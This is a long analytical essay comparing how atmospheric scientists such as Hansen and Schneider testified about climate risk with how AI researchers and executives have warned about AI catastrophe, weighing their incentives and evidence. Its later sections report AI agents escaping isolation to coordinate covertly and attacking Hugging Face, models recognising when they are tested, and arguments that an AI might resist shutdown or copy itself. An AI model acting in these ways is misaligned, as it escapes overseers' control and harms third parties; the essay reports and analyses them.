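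The two claims are different. Suppose that chance would produce such warming 1 percent of the time and that greenhouse gases would produce it 50 percent of the time (the second figure is invented). A senator who started by thinking the two explanations equally likely should have ended up 98 percent sure that greenhouse gases were responsible. One who started 10 percent sure should have ended up about 85 percent sure. Both would also have needed to rule out other causes. Hansen had some evidence against other causes, since satellites had found only small changes in the sun's output, and the cooling from two large volcanic eruptions had lasted only a few years.

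### Colleagues who thought it too soon

A few hours before Hansen testified, Ichtiaque Rasool, a chief scientist at NASA, raised the main objection at a meeting at the agency's headquarters. He said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-caused warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to make that claim.

Much of the anger that followed was about the drought, which most news stories said Hansen had blamed on the greenhouse effect. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious, and the geochemist Wally Broecker asked Hansen for a written clarification to read out at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen thought Namias was partly right, but he refused. He disagreed that there was no connection at all, and he feared that attention to a minor flaw would cast doubt on his testimony and "spoil any good" it had done. Rowland, by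 contrast, had announced a finding in 1976 that weakened his own case. The flaw in Hansen's testimony concerned a side issue, and he suspected that refusing might keep him from being elected to the Academy. Still, his refusal is a small example of what Kevin Fay had alleged about Rowland, that concern for his cause influenced what he said about the evidence.

The thermometers posed a more serious problem, because cities had grown up around many of them and made them read too warm. Tom Karl, a government expert on temperature records, checked the American figures against rural stations. He and a British colleague found that Hansen's group had overstated warming in the United States by about 0.3°C. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the global record was wrong by that much, about 0.5°C of the 0.8°C rise over the past century would remain. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University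 of Virginia, nevertheless wrote in the Washington Post that there might have been no global warming to speak of.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider accepted that the world was warming, but he was more cautious than Hansen about declaring the greenhouse signal detected. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, he said that being sure would take another decade or possibly two. He thought the best reason for concern was the well-tested physics of heat-trapping gases, rather than a few tenths of a degree in a noisy record. Yet he also thought it more likely than not that the world would warm by several degrees within 50 years. That forecast looks much too high, since at the pace measured between 1984 and 2017, about 0.2°C a decade, the rise would be about 1°C.

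That same month Richard Kerr, a reporter for Science, attended a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, largely about Hansen's testimony. His article was headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". In his memoir, Hansen quotes one participant as saying that in a secret ballot most of those present would say the greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr concluded that the critics disliked Hansen's failure to hedge but did not think he was demonstrably wrong. Hansen chose these quotations, so they may flatter him, but he also reports that the criticism was unanimous. The quotations suggest that his colleagues' private beliefs were much closer to his than their public statements were.

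Hansen thinks the reason is that scientists are penalized immediately for raising a false alarm, through peer review and funding decisions, but not for staying quiet while a danger grows. That is plausible, though almost any witness whose colleagues disagreed with him could use it as an excuse.

Hansen turned out to be right that the warming had exceeded natural variability. Schmidt compared the temperature record with a later simulation that included only natural influences. Every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations warmer than the simulation, even when he doubled its natural variability. But nobody had that simulation in 1988, and Schmidt concedes that Hansen was "going out on a little bit of a limb". The critics may well have been right that the evidence available then was not enough to support his claim.

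### A government scientist's testimony

Hansen directed a NASA institute, so NASA and the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviewed his written testimony before he delivered it. In 1988 they asked for minimal edits, which he accepted. He believes the presidential election distracted officials.

In May 1989 he was due to testify to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Al Gore, and this time OMB demanded three changes, which Hansen (2024) reproduces in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*. The most important was a new first-person paragraph in which Hansen would stress that his results on drought, storms and temperature were not "reliable predictions". OMB also inserted a sentence stating that scientists did not know how much of the growth in greenhouse gases was due to human activity rather than nature, though it agreed to exempt CFCs, which have no natural source.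 Lastly, Hansen had written that many ways of limiting carbon dioxide made sense whether or not one worried about warming. OMB changed this into a requirement that any such policy *should* make sense on other grounds.

Hansen faxed Gore and suggested that he ask about the new paragraph. At the hearing, Hansen told the senators that he had not written the paragraph and did not agree with it (Hansen, 1989, in *Climate Surprises*, the hearing record). He objected to the government altering the science, but not to its reviewing statements about policy. He was also scrupulous under friendly questioning. He called OMB's sentence about natural causes "scientifically correct", though he would not have added it himself. When Gore accused the administration of being scared of the truth, Hansen reminded him that truth and opinion are different.

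Hansen took a risk by exposing his employer, but Gore promised to fight any retaliation, and an administration spokesman said there would be none. Hansen also used the 1989 hearing to ask for more money to train climate researchers, and at the NASA meeting the year before he had suggested that a $2 million research programme should have been $20 million. A scientist who wants his field to grow has a reason to call its subject urgent. But Hansen could presumably have sought funding more comfortably without contradicting the White House in front of television cameras.

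### Three futures and what happened

The projections that Hansen showed in 1988 came from a paper that had already passed peer review. Since he could not know how much gas people would emit, he ran his model on three assumptions:

| Scenario | Assumed growth of greenhouse gases | Projected warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Assumed forcing compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Business as usual | 0.33°C | Almost double |
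| B | Intermediate | 0.28°C | 20 to 30 percent too high |
| C | Drastic cuts, with no net growth after 2000 | 0.16°C | About 40 percent too low |

The planet actually warmed by 0.19°C or 0.21°C a decade, depending on the dataset. The trends and the comparison of forcings are Schmidt's. *Radiative forcing* is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by something such as added carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. At the 1989 hearing Hansen held up a Christmas tree bulb to explain it. The gases added since 1958 were heating each square metre of the planet by 1.1 watts, about as much as the bulb gave out. (He later heard that people had wondered what all the fuss was about.)

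Scenario A caused lasting trouble, partly because of how Hansen described it. His paper said that A "must eventually be on the high side of reality" and called B perhaps the most plausible, but in the Senate he described A as "business as usual", so a listener could reasonably have taken it as his forecast. Michaels later told Congress that the predictions had been wrong by 300 percent. According to Schmidt, Michaels based this on a graph from which he had erased B and C.

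Scenario B still projected too much warming, mainly because Hansen assumed too much growth in CFCs. He designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before the Montreal Protocol. That treaty, which grew out of the ozone warnings, restricted CFCs and so made the best-known climate projection look worse. Reducing B's trend by 20 to 30 percent to match the real forcing gives 0.20 to 0.22°C a decade, almost exactly the observed rate. The adjustment is approximate because temperature does not respond to forcing in strict proportion.

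Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, made a similar correction for 17 projections published from 1970 onwards. Schmidt was one of the authors. They compared each projection with temperatures from its publication to 2017, or to the end of the model run if that came sooner. Then, to separate errors in physics from errors in assumed emissions, they calculated how strongly each model, and the real planet, had responded to forcing:

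implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the answer is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. If forcing grows by 0.4 watts in a decade and the planet warms by 0.2°C, the implied response is 1.85°C. A modeller who had expected 0.6 watts and 0.3°C would have overestimated the warming by half but would get the same 1.85°C, because the error was in the emissions forecast, not the physics.

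On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. All three of Hansen's 1988 scenarios failed, A and B because they were too warm and C because it was too cool. On implied response, 14 of the 17 passed, including A and B. Scenario C failed again, but Hausfather and colleagues attribute this to the method, which works badly when forcing stops growing, as it roughly did in C after 2000. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider, whose model responded too weakly, also failed.

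This is a good record, although a little weaker than 14 out of 17 suggests. Wide confidence intervals make the test easier to pass, and three of the 17 projections came from a single paper. Some 1970s modellers were also lucky that their errors offset each other. They ignored the time that oceans take to warm, which made their projections too high, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too low. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, describes the most accurate early projection, from 1972, as "somewhat fortuitous". The evaluation also covers only global average temperature, so it cannot confirm what Hansen said about summers in Washington or droughts in the Midwest.

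### Schneider on being honest and effective

Before the 1988 hearing, Hansen prepared a line for the press: "It is time to stop waffling so much." He forgot to say it to the senators but gave it to reporters afterwards, and Time was among the publications that printed it. The remark was too short to include the caveats from his written statement.

ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009) reproduces a 1989 interview in which Schneider told Discover magazine that scientists who want to reduce a danger need public support, and therefore media coverage, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

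Critics often left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon misquoted the passage in APS News, the American Physical Society's newsletter, which then printed a correction. Schneider explained in his own APS News article that he had been complaining about soundbites, because nobody gets enough airtime to cover all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

The full quotation clears Schneider of recommending dishonesty, but he was also saying that a scientist who gets on television will probably have left doubts out. Stanford University's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* reports that his advice was stricter by 2001. He said scientists who engage in advocacy should identify their own values with colleagues' help, because people cannot correct a bias they do not see. They should also give explicit probabilities, label speculation and never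 use fear as a tool. Schneider warned that politicians assume an advocate is hiding contrary evidence, because they would do so themselves.

Hansen's written testimony met these standards fairly well. He gave numbers and admitted gaps, and the worst confusion came from other people's summaries. He later became much harsher, telling Congress in 2008 that the heads of fossil fuel companies "should be tried for crimes against humanity". That is a moral and legal judgement, and the accuracy of his temperature projections is no reason to accept it.

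### The charge of overstatement

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that climate advocates, including some scientists, have abandoned honest uncertainty since 1988. Its author accepts that people are warming the planet and thinks the uncertainty itself is reason enough to act, but objects to false precision and exaggerated harm. Campaigners treated targets such as 1.5°C as sharp thresholds, although the risk rises gradually, and in 2018 the Guardian described a deadline for meeting that target as "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". Researchers also used RCP8.5, a scenario with implausibly heavy coal use, to represent business as usual.

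The criticism of RCP8.5 is strong, and it recalls Hansen's description of scenario A. Climate scientists have made it themselves, including Hausfather and Glen Peters, who called the business-as-usual label misleading in a 2020 Nature article. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that RCP8.5 had closely tracked total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning up to mid-century. That is a fair defence of short-range studies, but it does not support claims about 2100, when the scenario's coal use matters most.

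The essay is less convincing on *event attribution*, in which researchers estimate how much climate change altered the odds of a particular heat wave or storm. One study found that warming had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely, and the essay objects that warming made it only about one degree hotter. Both can be true. If the hottest spell of each year varies with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, one extra degree makes a once-in-740-years event 30 times more likely, so that it happens once in 25 years. But someone who hears only the multiple will probably imagine a larger change in temperature, so a careful scientist would give both numbers.

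The essay also reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has found heat waves and heavy rain growing more intense, as Hansen expected. In 1989 he also called it "very likely" that droughts would intensify at low and middle latitudes, but the panel found no major global shift in droughts. Its 2021 report did find, with medium confidence, that people had worsened some kinds of drought in some regions, so his drought prediction has been partly right so far.

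Hansen now disagrees with many colleagues again. In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), he and his co-authors argued that cleaner air, with fewer particles to reflect sunlight, would speed up warming from 0.18°C a decade to at least 0.27°C. They also estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 4.8°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. The climatologist Michael Mann replied that they had not made their case and that warming was proceeding much as standard models had projected. Hansen's position on the rate has since grown stronger. In 2025 Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators each year, put human-caused warming at 0.27°C a decade for 2015–2024. The higher sensitivity remains much more doubtful, and Hansen's 1988 projections offer it little support. The model he used then had a sensitivity of 4.2°C, and Schmidt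 suggests that about 3.6°C would have matched the observed warming better.

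## AI researchers as witnesses, and what they had to gain or lose

Rowland and Hansen worked for public institutions and warned about gases from other people's products. Most of the AI researchers who warn of disaster helped build the technology they warn about, and some still sell it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run OpenAI and Anthropic, and have warned about loss of control while releasing new models. Hinton and Coxon gave up jobs in the industry, while Bengio has spent almost his whole career at universities.

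### Hinton after Google

In April 2023 Hinton gave up the post he had held at Google for more than ten years so that he could speak freely. He said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, and his requests were modest. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported that he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic", partly because China would not join it, and wanted companies to continue while putting comparable resources into safety.

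Hinton gave much fuller formal testimony to a Canadian Senate committee on 26 February 2026. According to the transcript, the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he set aside two of his ten minutes for the risks. He began with harms AI already causes, such as mass surveillance and phishing, moved on to new viruses and autonomous weapons, and ended with "a longer-term existential threat" from machines more intelligent than people. He said most experts expect such machines within 20 years.

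Hinton used the rest of his time to explain how chatbots work, and this explanation was his evidence. Most early AI researchers thought that understanding a sentence meant translating it into logical symbols. Hinton said that a language model instead turns each word into thousands of features (for "cat", these include having whiskers and being a predator) and adjusts them until the words fit together. He believes that brains do much the same, and that the models therefore really do understand what they are saying. He told the senators that once people see this, the prospect of more intelligent models becomes much scarier.

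Hinton helped to invent the technology, but his argument was theoretical, and he cited no test in which a model had resisted control. A machine that understands sentences need not want to control anything, and although Hinton spoke of stopping the new beings from "wanting to take control", he didn't explain why they would want to.

He made his most specific requests about the nearest dangers. He said governments should make companies test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results, and that releasing one without extensive checks on whether it encourages suicide should be a crime. He wanted Canada to join Europe and other middle-sized powers in demanding this, since American companies would not want to split their market. He also wanted economists to study how a government could raise taxes once AI had replaced many workers. For the existential threat, he asked only for research,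 which he thought perhaps 1 percent of AI researchers were doing. His own idea is to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he said nobody knows whether that is possible.

Hinton was candid about what he did not know. He declined to answer questions about cybersecurity and about keeping unregulated chatbots out of Canada, admitted that his 2016 forecast about radiologists had failed, and said nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years. On policy he called himself "a complete amateur". Senator Flordeliz Osler replied that nobody at the table would call him an amateur at anything. Her compliment shows how easily a scientist's authority spreads to subjects on which he has just disclaimed it. (He was not always so careful himself. He also speculated, on little evidence, about the motives of American officials.)

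### A danger without a known remedy

Another senator, Katherine Hay, asked how a government could legislate for maternal instincts. Hinton answered that nobody knows the solution to the existential threat from AI, whereas climate change has a known remedy: "Just stop burning carbon and plant a lot of trees."

Rowland and Molina could name the product that had to be restricted to protect the ozone layer. They could also calculate roughly what restricting it would achieve, because halving emissions of a CFC eventually halves the amount in the air. A legislator who accepts Hinton's warning learns mostly what to fund, and no formula connects spending on AI safety research with a lower chance of losing control of AI.

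But Hinton reaches this contrast by setting aside an obvious remedy. "Stop building more capable AI" is as simple a remedy as "stop burning carbon", and some people advocate it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban. Hinton told the Canadian senators that he does not believe in slowing AI down, because it will be too useful in health care, education and almost every industry.

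Usefulness is at most part of the difference, because fossil fuels were extremely useful too. The availability of substitutes matters more. Solar panels supply electricity without the carbon, and manufacturers found other propellants for spray cans, but nobody yet knows how to build superhuman intelligence without the danger.

Hinton offers no remedy, which counts slightly in his favour as a witness, since he can hardly be exaggerating the danger to promote one. Bengio founded an institute to develop his own approach, so he is more open to that suspicion.

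Hinton also gave the senators two comparisons with climate change. He likened technology companies' complaint that regulation will hinder innovation to "Big Oil" saying that environmental rules would mean less oil. He said the complaint is true but is no reason to do without rules. He also models his public role on the climate debate. Energy companies got what they wanted from governments until the public understood that burning carbon causes warming, and he hopes that educating people about AI will create similar pressure. Both comparisons are about lobbying and public opinion, and he did not claim that anyone should believe him because climate scientists had been right.

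### Bengio and the burden of proof

Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. He also said that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against loss of control.

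He supplied the step missing from Hinton's later account. The people who write a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, so one party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Designers likewise cannot specify everything they want from an AI, so it may pursue its goal in ways they never intended. It will also achieve almost any goal more reliably if nobody turns it off. A capable system could therefore conclude that it must prevent people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

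Bengio supported this with observation and argument. Non-experts had coaxed GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, into giving advice on pandemic germs, and a program named AutoGPT had turned a chatbot into something that could act on the internet. On superhuman AI, he mostly asked questions, such as whether it would be impossible for such a system to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or pay people to help it. He thought it would be hard to guarantee that it couldn't. This places the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI is safe. Hansen, by contrast, had accepted the burden himself in 1988, when he tried to show that the warming was too large to be chance.

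Bengio also advocated for policy much more than Hansen had that day. He asked for licences for those with access to the most capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent audits, and criminal penalties for developing systems with dangerous capabilities. He wanted a treaty, a United Nations agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy, and investment on the scale of the space programme.

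At the UN Security Council in September 2026, he again called for licensing and pointed out that the AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He also urged governments to reject the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling the race "the product of choices".

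Bengio's and Hinton's warnings overlap more than a listener might suppose. In 2023 Bengio repeated Hinton's argument that computers can share what they learn much faster than people can, and he thanked the Toronto researcher Roger Grosse for comments on his testimony. Hinton told the Canadian senators that Grosse had encouraged him to take an interest in safety. Hinton and Bengio drew on some of the same people and ideas, whereas two pairs of chemists had worked out the chlorine cycle from different starting points. When Bengio cites the companies' admissions, he gives them a wider audience but adds no new observation.

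### Employees who resign

On 17 September 2024 the same Senate subcommittee heard from former insiders. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified that AI able to do most human work could arrive in as little as three years, and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He also said that for long periods security was so weak that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced systems. Helen Toner, who had lost her seat on OpenAI's board after voting to dismiss Altman, told the senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building such AI. Both asked for independent checks on the companies and legal protection for whistleblowers.

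Unlike his forecast, Saunders's remark about security describes a particular company at a particular time, and an auditor could check it. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known it, so a former employee has an advantage over a professor on such a question.

Coxon's case against his employers, two years later, was a mixture of the two. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they must be first because nobody else would act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed a long Turkish translation of his post, includes his hope that "warning shots" would make it easier for American companies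 to agree on a slower pace. His example was the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and asked researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions.

Besides that attack, his evidence was what he had seen at work. He told Axios that models recognising when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the job. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He was honest to say so, but it means his most damaging charge against the company is a prediction.

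Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, alongside other former insiders. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported that a former OpenAI researcher compared safety fixes to duct tape that will fall off later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders arranged the briefing for 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Private briefings may well produce franker discussion, but without a public record nobody can check their predictions thirty years later, as Schmidt did with Hansen's testimony.

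### Executives who keep building

Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, though this was not quite formal testimony because the Council is not a legislature. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported, but he also cautioned against "doomerism". Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

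Altman and Amodei asked for less than Bengio did. Altman wanted international standards, fast, accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested evaluations that keep pace with the technology, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

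Both men relied mainly on their own authority. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the speaker with an incident to describe, and he drew a different lesson from it. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes his objection to "fear-based narratives" and his view that the biggest risk is a few companies and countries having powerful AI while everyone else goes without. He recommended open-source models, which are his company's business.

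Amodei and Altman both promised to slow down if they recognised a threat. ABC News noted that their companies had both released new models in the week or so since the two men first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Du Pont made a similar promise in 1975, to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but it judged the evidence itself and took nearly 13 years to act. A promise to slow down for safety has the same weakness unless somebody outside the company decides when slowing down is necessary.

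### What speaking out costs

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, too early to keep any of his shares, which start to vest after six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he gains a little if frightening talk makes AI companies look more valuable, and loses if it leads to a ban. Most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares, so leaving cost them less.

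In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing staff they would lose their vested shares unless they signed a promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, although he thought the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise, so Kokotajlo may have lost less than he expected.

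Such promises distort what the public hears by silencing both former employees who think the company is reckless and those who think its warnings are a sales pitch.

People who leave AI companies lose access as well as money. Hinton told the Canadian senators that he knows what leading people in the industry think because many are his former students. One of them had left the Vector Institute in Toronto, where he could have 100 specialised processors, to work for Elon Musk, who could give him 100,000. Hinton said that professors now often take a second job with a large company to get such resources. This makes it difficult to be an independent witness, since researchers with no stake in the companies see less of the newest systems. Rowland did not have this problem with CFCs, because they were in the air everywhere.

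Hinton and Bengio had another kind of stake in their past work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI, understanding the argument and still "looking the other way", because he felt good about his research. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 proved much better than he had expected. Most people would rather believe that their life's work is good for the world, so a pioneer who decides otherwise is resisting an obvious bias. But a scientist who says that his invention could end the world is also implying that it is important, and Bengio warns that people on both sides, himself included, are prone to self-serving thinking.

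Money does little to explain Hinton's or Bengio's warnings. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and could afford to go, since Google had paid $44 million for his three-person company a decade earlier. Bengio has raised $30 million for LawZero and now co-chairs a UN panel on AI, but in 2016 he had already obtained a grant of 94 million Canadian dollars, the largest in his university's history, without any talk of extinction.

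Christiano has a more obvious interest, since he announced his warning together with a new job in AI safety, and the job matters more if the danger is real. But he was also contradicting his own earlier opinion. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### Ng, LeCun and the charge of regulatory advantage

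Some critics think the main gain from such warnings is regulation that favors large companies. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that large technology companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction to squash competition from open-source developers, who publish models for others to use and modify. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and doubts that AI threatens humanity, made a similar accusation the same week. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) quotes his prediction that if the "fear-mongering" succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

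A fixed licensing cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If complying with a licence cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models.

Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which is hard to reconcile with a plot by big companies. This is a good defence of Hinton, but not of Altman. LeCun had made a subtler charge, telling Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Good motives don't answer that charge, because it concerns the effects of what the two men were doing.

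Bengio answered that nobody knows AI to be safe and that the stakes are too high to assume it is. He partly agreed with LeCun, calling the concentration of power the second problem after existential risk, and he urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as companies. In his Senate testimony he had proposed that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations should have to spread the benefits of AI to the public. But he had also proposed limiting access to advanced models and their code, which was what LeCun feared.

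A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a test of Ng's version of the charge. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have had little direct effect on most small developers. If OpenAI had been talking about extinction to get regulation, it could have supported the bill, but it opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton, who supported it, told the Canadian senators that it was "rather mild". The governor vetoed the bill. The test is imperfect because critics thought the bill would discourage large companies from releasing open models that smaller ones rely on. Still, OpenAI's opposition does not fit a simple story in which the biggest companies frighten legislators into regulating them.

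Ng and LeCun had interests of their own. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away. LeCun has since left that post, and TVW reports that he still regards "capture and centralized control" as the biggest danger from AI.

He may be right about the effect of licensing and could still be wrong about the risk. When governments restricted CFCs, they created a market for substitutes that Du Pont was well placed to supply, but that advantage had no bearing on whether chlorine destroys ozone.

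### When the seller agrees with the warning

| Witnesses | What they could lose | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina | Invitations, students, influence | Research grants, prizes |
| Hansen | Colleagues' goodwill, his post at NASA | Money for climate research, fame |
| Hinton and Bengio | Pride in their past work, access to companies | Influence, a new institute in Bengio's case |
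| AI staff who resign | Salary, unvested shares, access | Publicity, a career in AI safety |
| Altman and Amodei | Sales, freedom from regulation | Investors, recruits, rules that burden smaller rivals |

The atmospheric scientists had modest sums at stake by comparison. The companies that stood to lose from their warnings opposed them, and CFC manufacturers disputed the ozone warning for more than a decade. The AI industry is divided over whether AI's risks are real. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference on 23 October 2026 that tobacco companies had lied about cancer and oil companies about the climate, and that "part of big AI" now says the risks are fake (RadarOnline, *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade*, 2026). Two of the leading AI companies, however, had just told the Security Council that the risks are real.

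If a CFC manufacturer had said in 1975 that spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, the statement would have been strong evidence because it went against the company's interest. Harming ozone did not make spray cans more useful to customers. But the abilities that make AI dangerous are largely the ones customers pay for. A model that can break into any computer, or do research without help, is frightening and valuable for the same reason. An AI executive who warns about his product is therefore also describing how powerful it is.

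A warning about AI is weaker evidence of the speaker's sincerity when he stands to gain from giving it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive who believed AI might kill everyone would say so half the time, and that one who did not believe it would say so one time in 20. Hearing the warning should then multiply the odds that he believes it by ten. If the unbeliever would say so two times in five, because it impresses investors, the odds rise by only a quarter. The multiplier is called a *likelihood ratio*, and it is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is only that the executive believes what he says, and he could be sincere but mistaken. Coxon could be mistaken too, although his lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he said.

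Warnings do have drawbacks for the companies. In the Senate on 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, cited leading researchers on the danger of extinction. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reported that he plans to reintroduce his bill in January. A company that wanted only publicity could surely get it in ways less likely to help outlaw its main project.

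The content of a warning can also help distinguish an admission from an advertisement. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic believes it has "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks, which a customer could take as a recommendation. Hubinger, who works for Amodei, wrote in September that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one, an admission with no obvious commercial benefit.

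Private statements would be even better evidence. If a company exaggerates the danger for effect, its staff should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers do the opposite, choosing sensible-sounding words for the press but expressing fear to colleagues, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. That is one man's account, but a court or a committee with the power to demand documents could check it. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues made a similar comparison for Exxon in 2023, using internal documents to show that its scientists had forecast global warming accurately while the company was stressing doubt in public.

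The most convincing evidence would be a company giving up something it badly wants. Before Sanders's speech, Amodei announced what seems to be such a sacrifice. IBTimes UK described it as a delay in training Anthropic's next frontier model while the company strengthened its safety measures, but Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described it as a halt to developing the company's most advanced models. A short delay might do Anthropic little harm, particularly if its rivals also slowed down, but a long halt while competitors carried on would be very hard to explain as marketing.

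## The evidence behind the AI warnings, set beside the atmospheric evidence

The argument that AI could cause human extinction usually has four steps. AI systems become more capable than people, they acquire goals that their makers did not intend, they resist correction, and the result is irreversible and kills everyone. If any step fails, extinction does not happen this way, though it could still happen in other ways, such as a person using AI to design a pathogen. The evidence is good for the first step and gets weaker with each later one, and the last step rests almost entirely on reasoning.

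### More capable than people

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models released since 2019. It then calculated how long a task, measured by the time people needed, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months and had reached roughly an hour. That figure is long out of date. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked for days at a stretch, found previously unknown flaws in real software and used several of them in sequence.

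These are measurements and observations, but they mostly concern software, where a computer can check the answer. Predicting systems that outdo people at everything requires extrapolating from them. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a system matching the best AI researchers would be dangerous enough, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies and use them to build something better within months. This is theory, and such progress would face obvious limits. According to the Senate of Canada transcript, Hinton told senators that chips and energy are the main limits on progress and that new scientific ideas may be necessary too. The copies might supply those ideas, but the number of chips would still limit their work.

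### Goals that nobody intended

Bengio had told the US Senate that an AI can follow its instructions to the letter and defeat their purpose. In his essay he says when this should happen. A company gives a system a goal and a written approximation of what is unacceptable. If the system can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a way, and it tends to find readings that fit the wording but not the intent. On this account, problems should occur mostly on tasks that are very hard or impossible.

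In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a test of this. To measure how well its models could break into software, it launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

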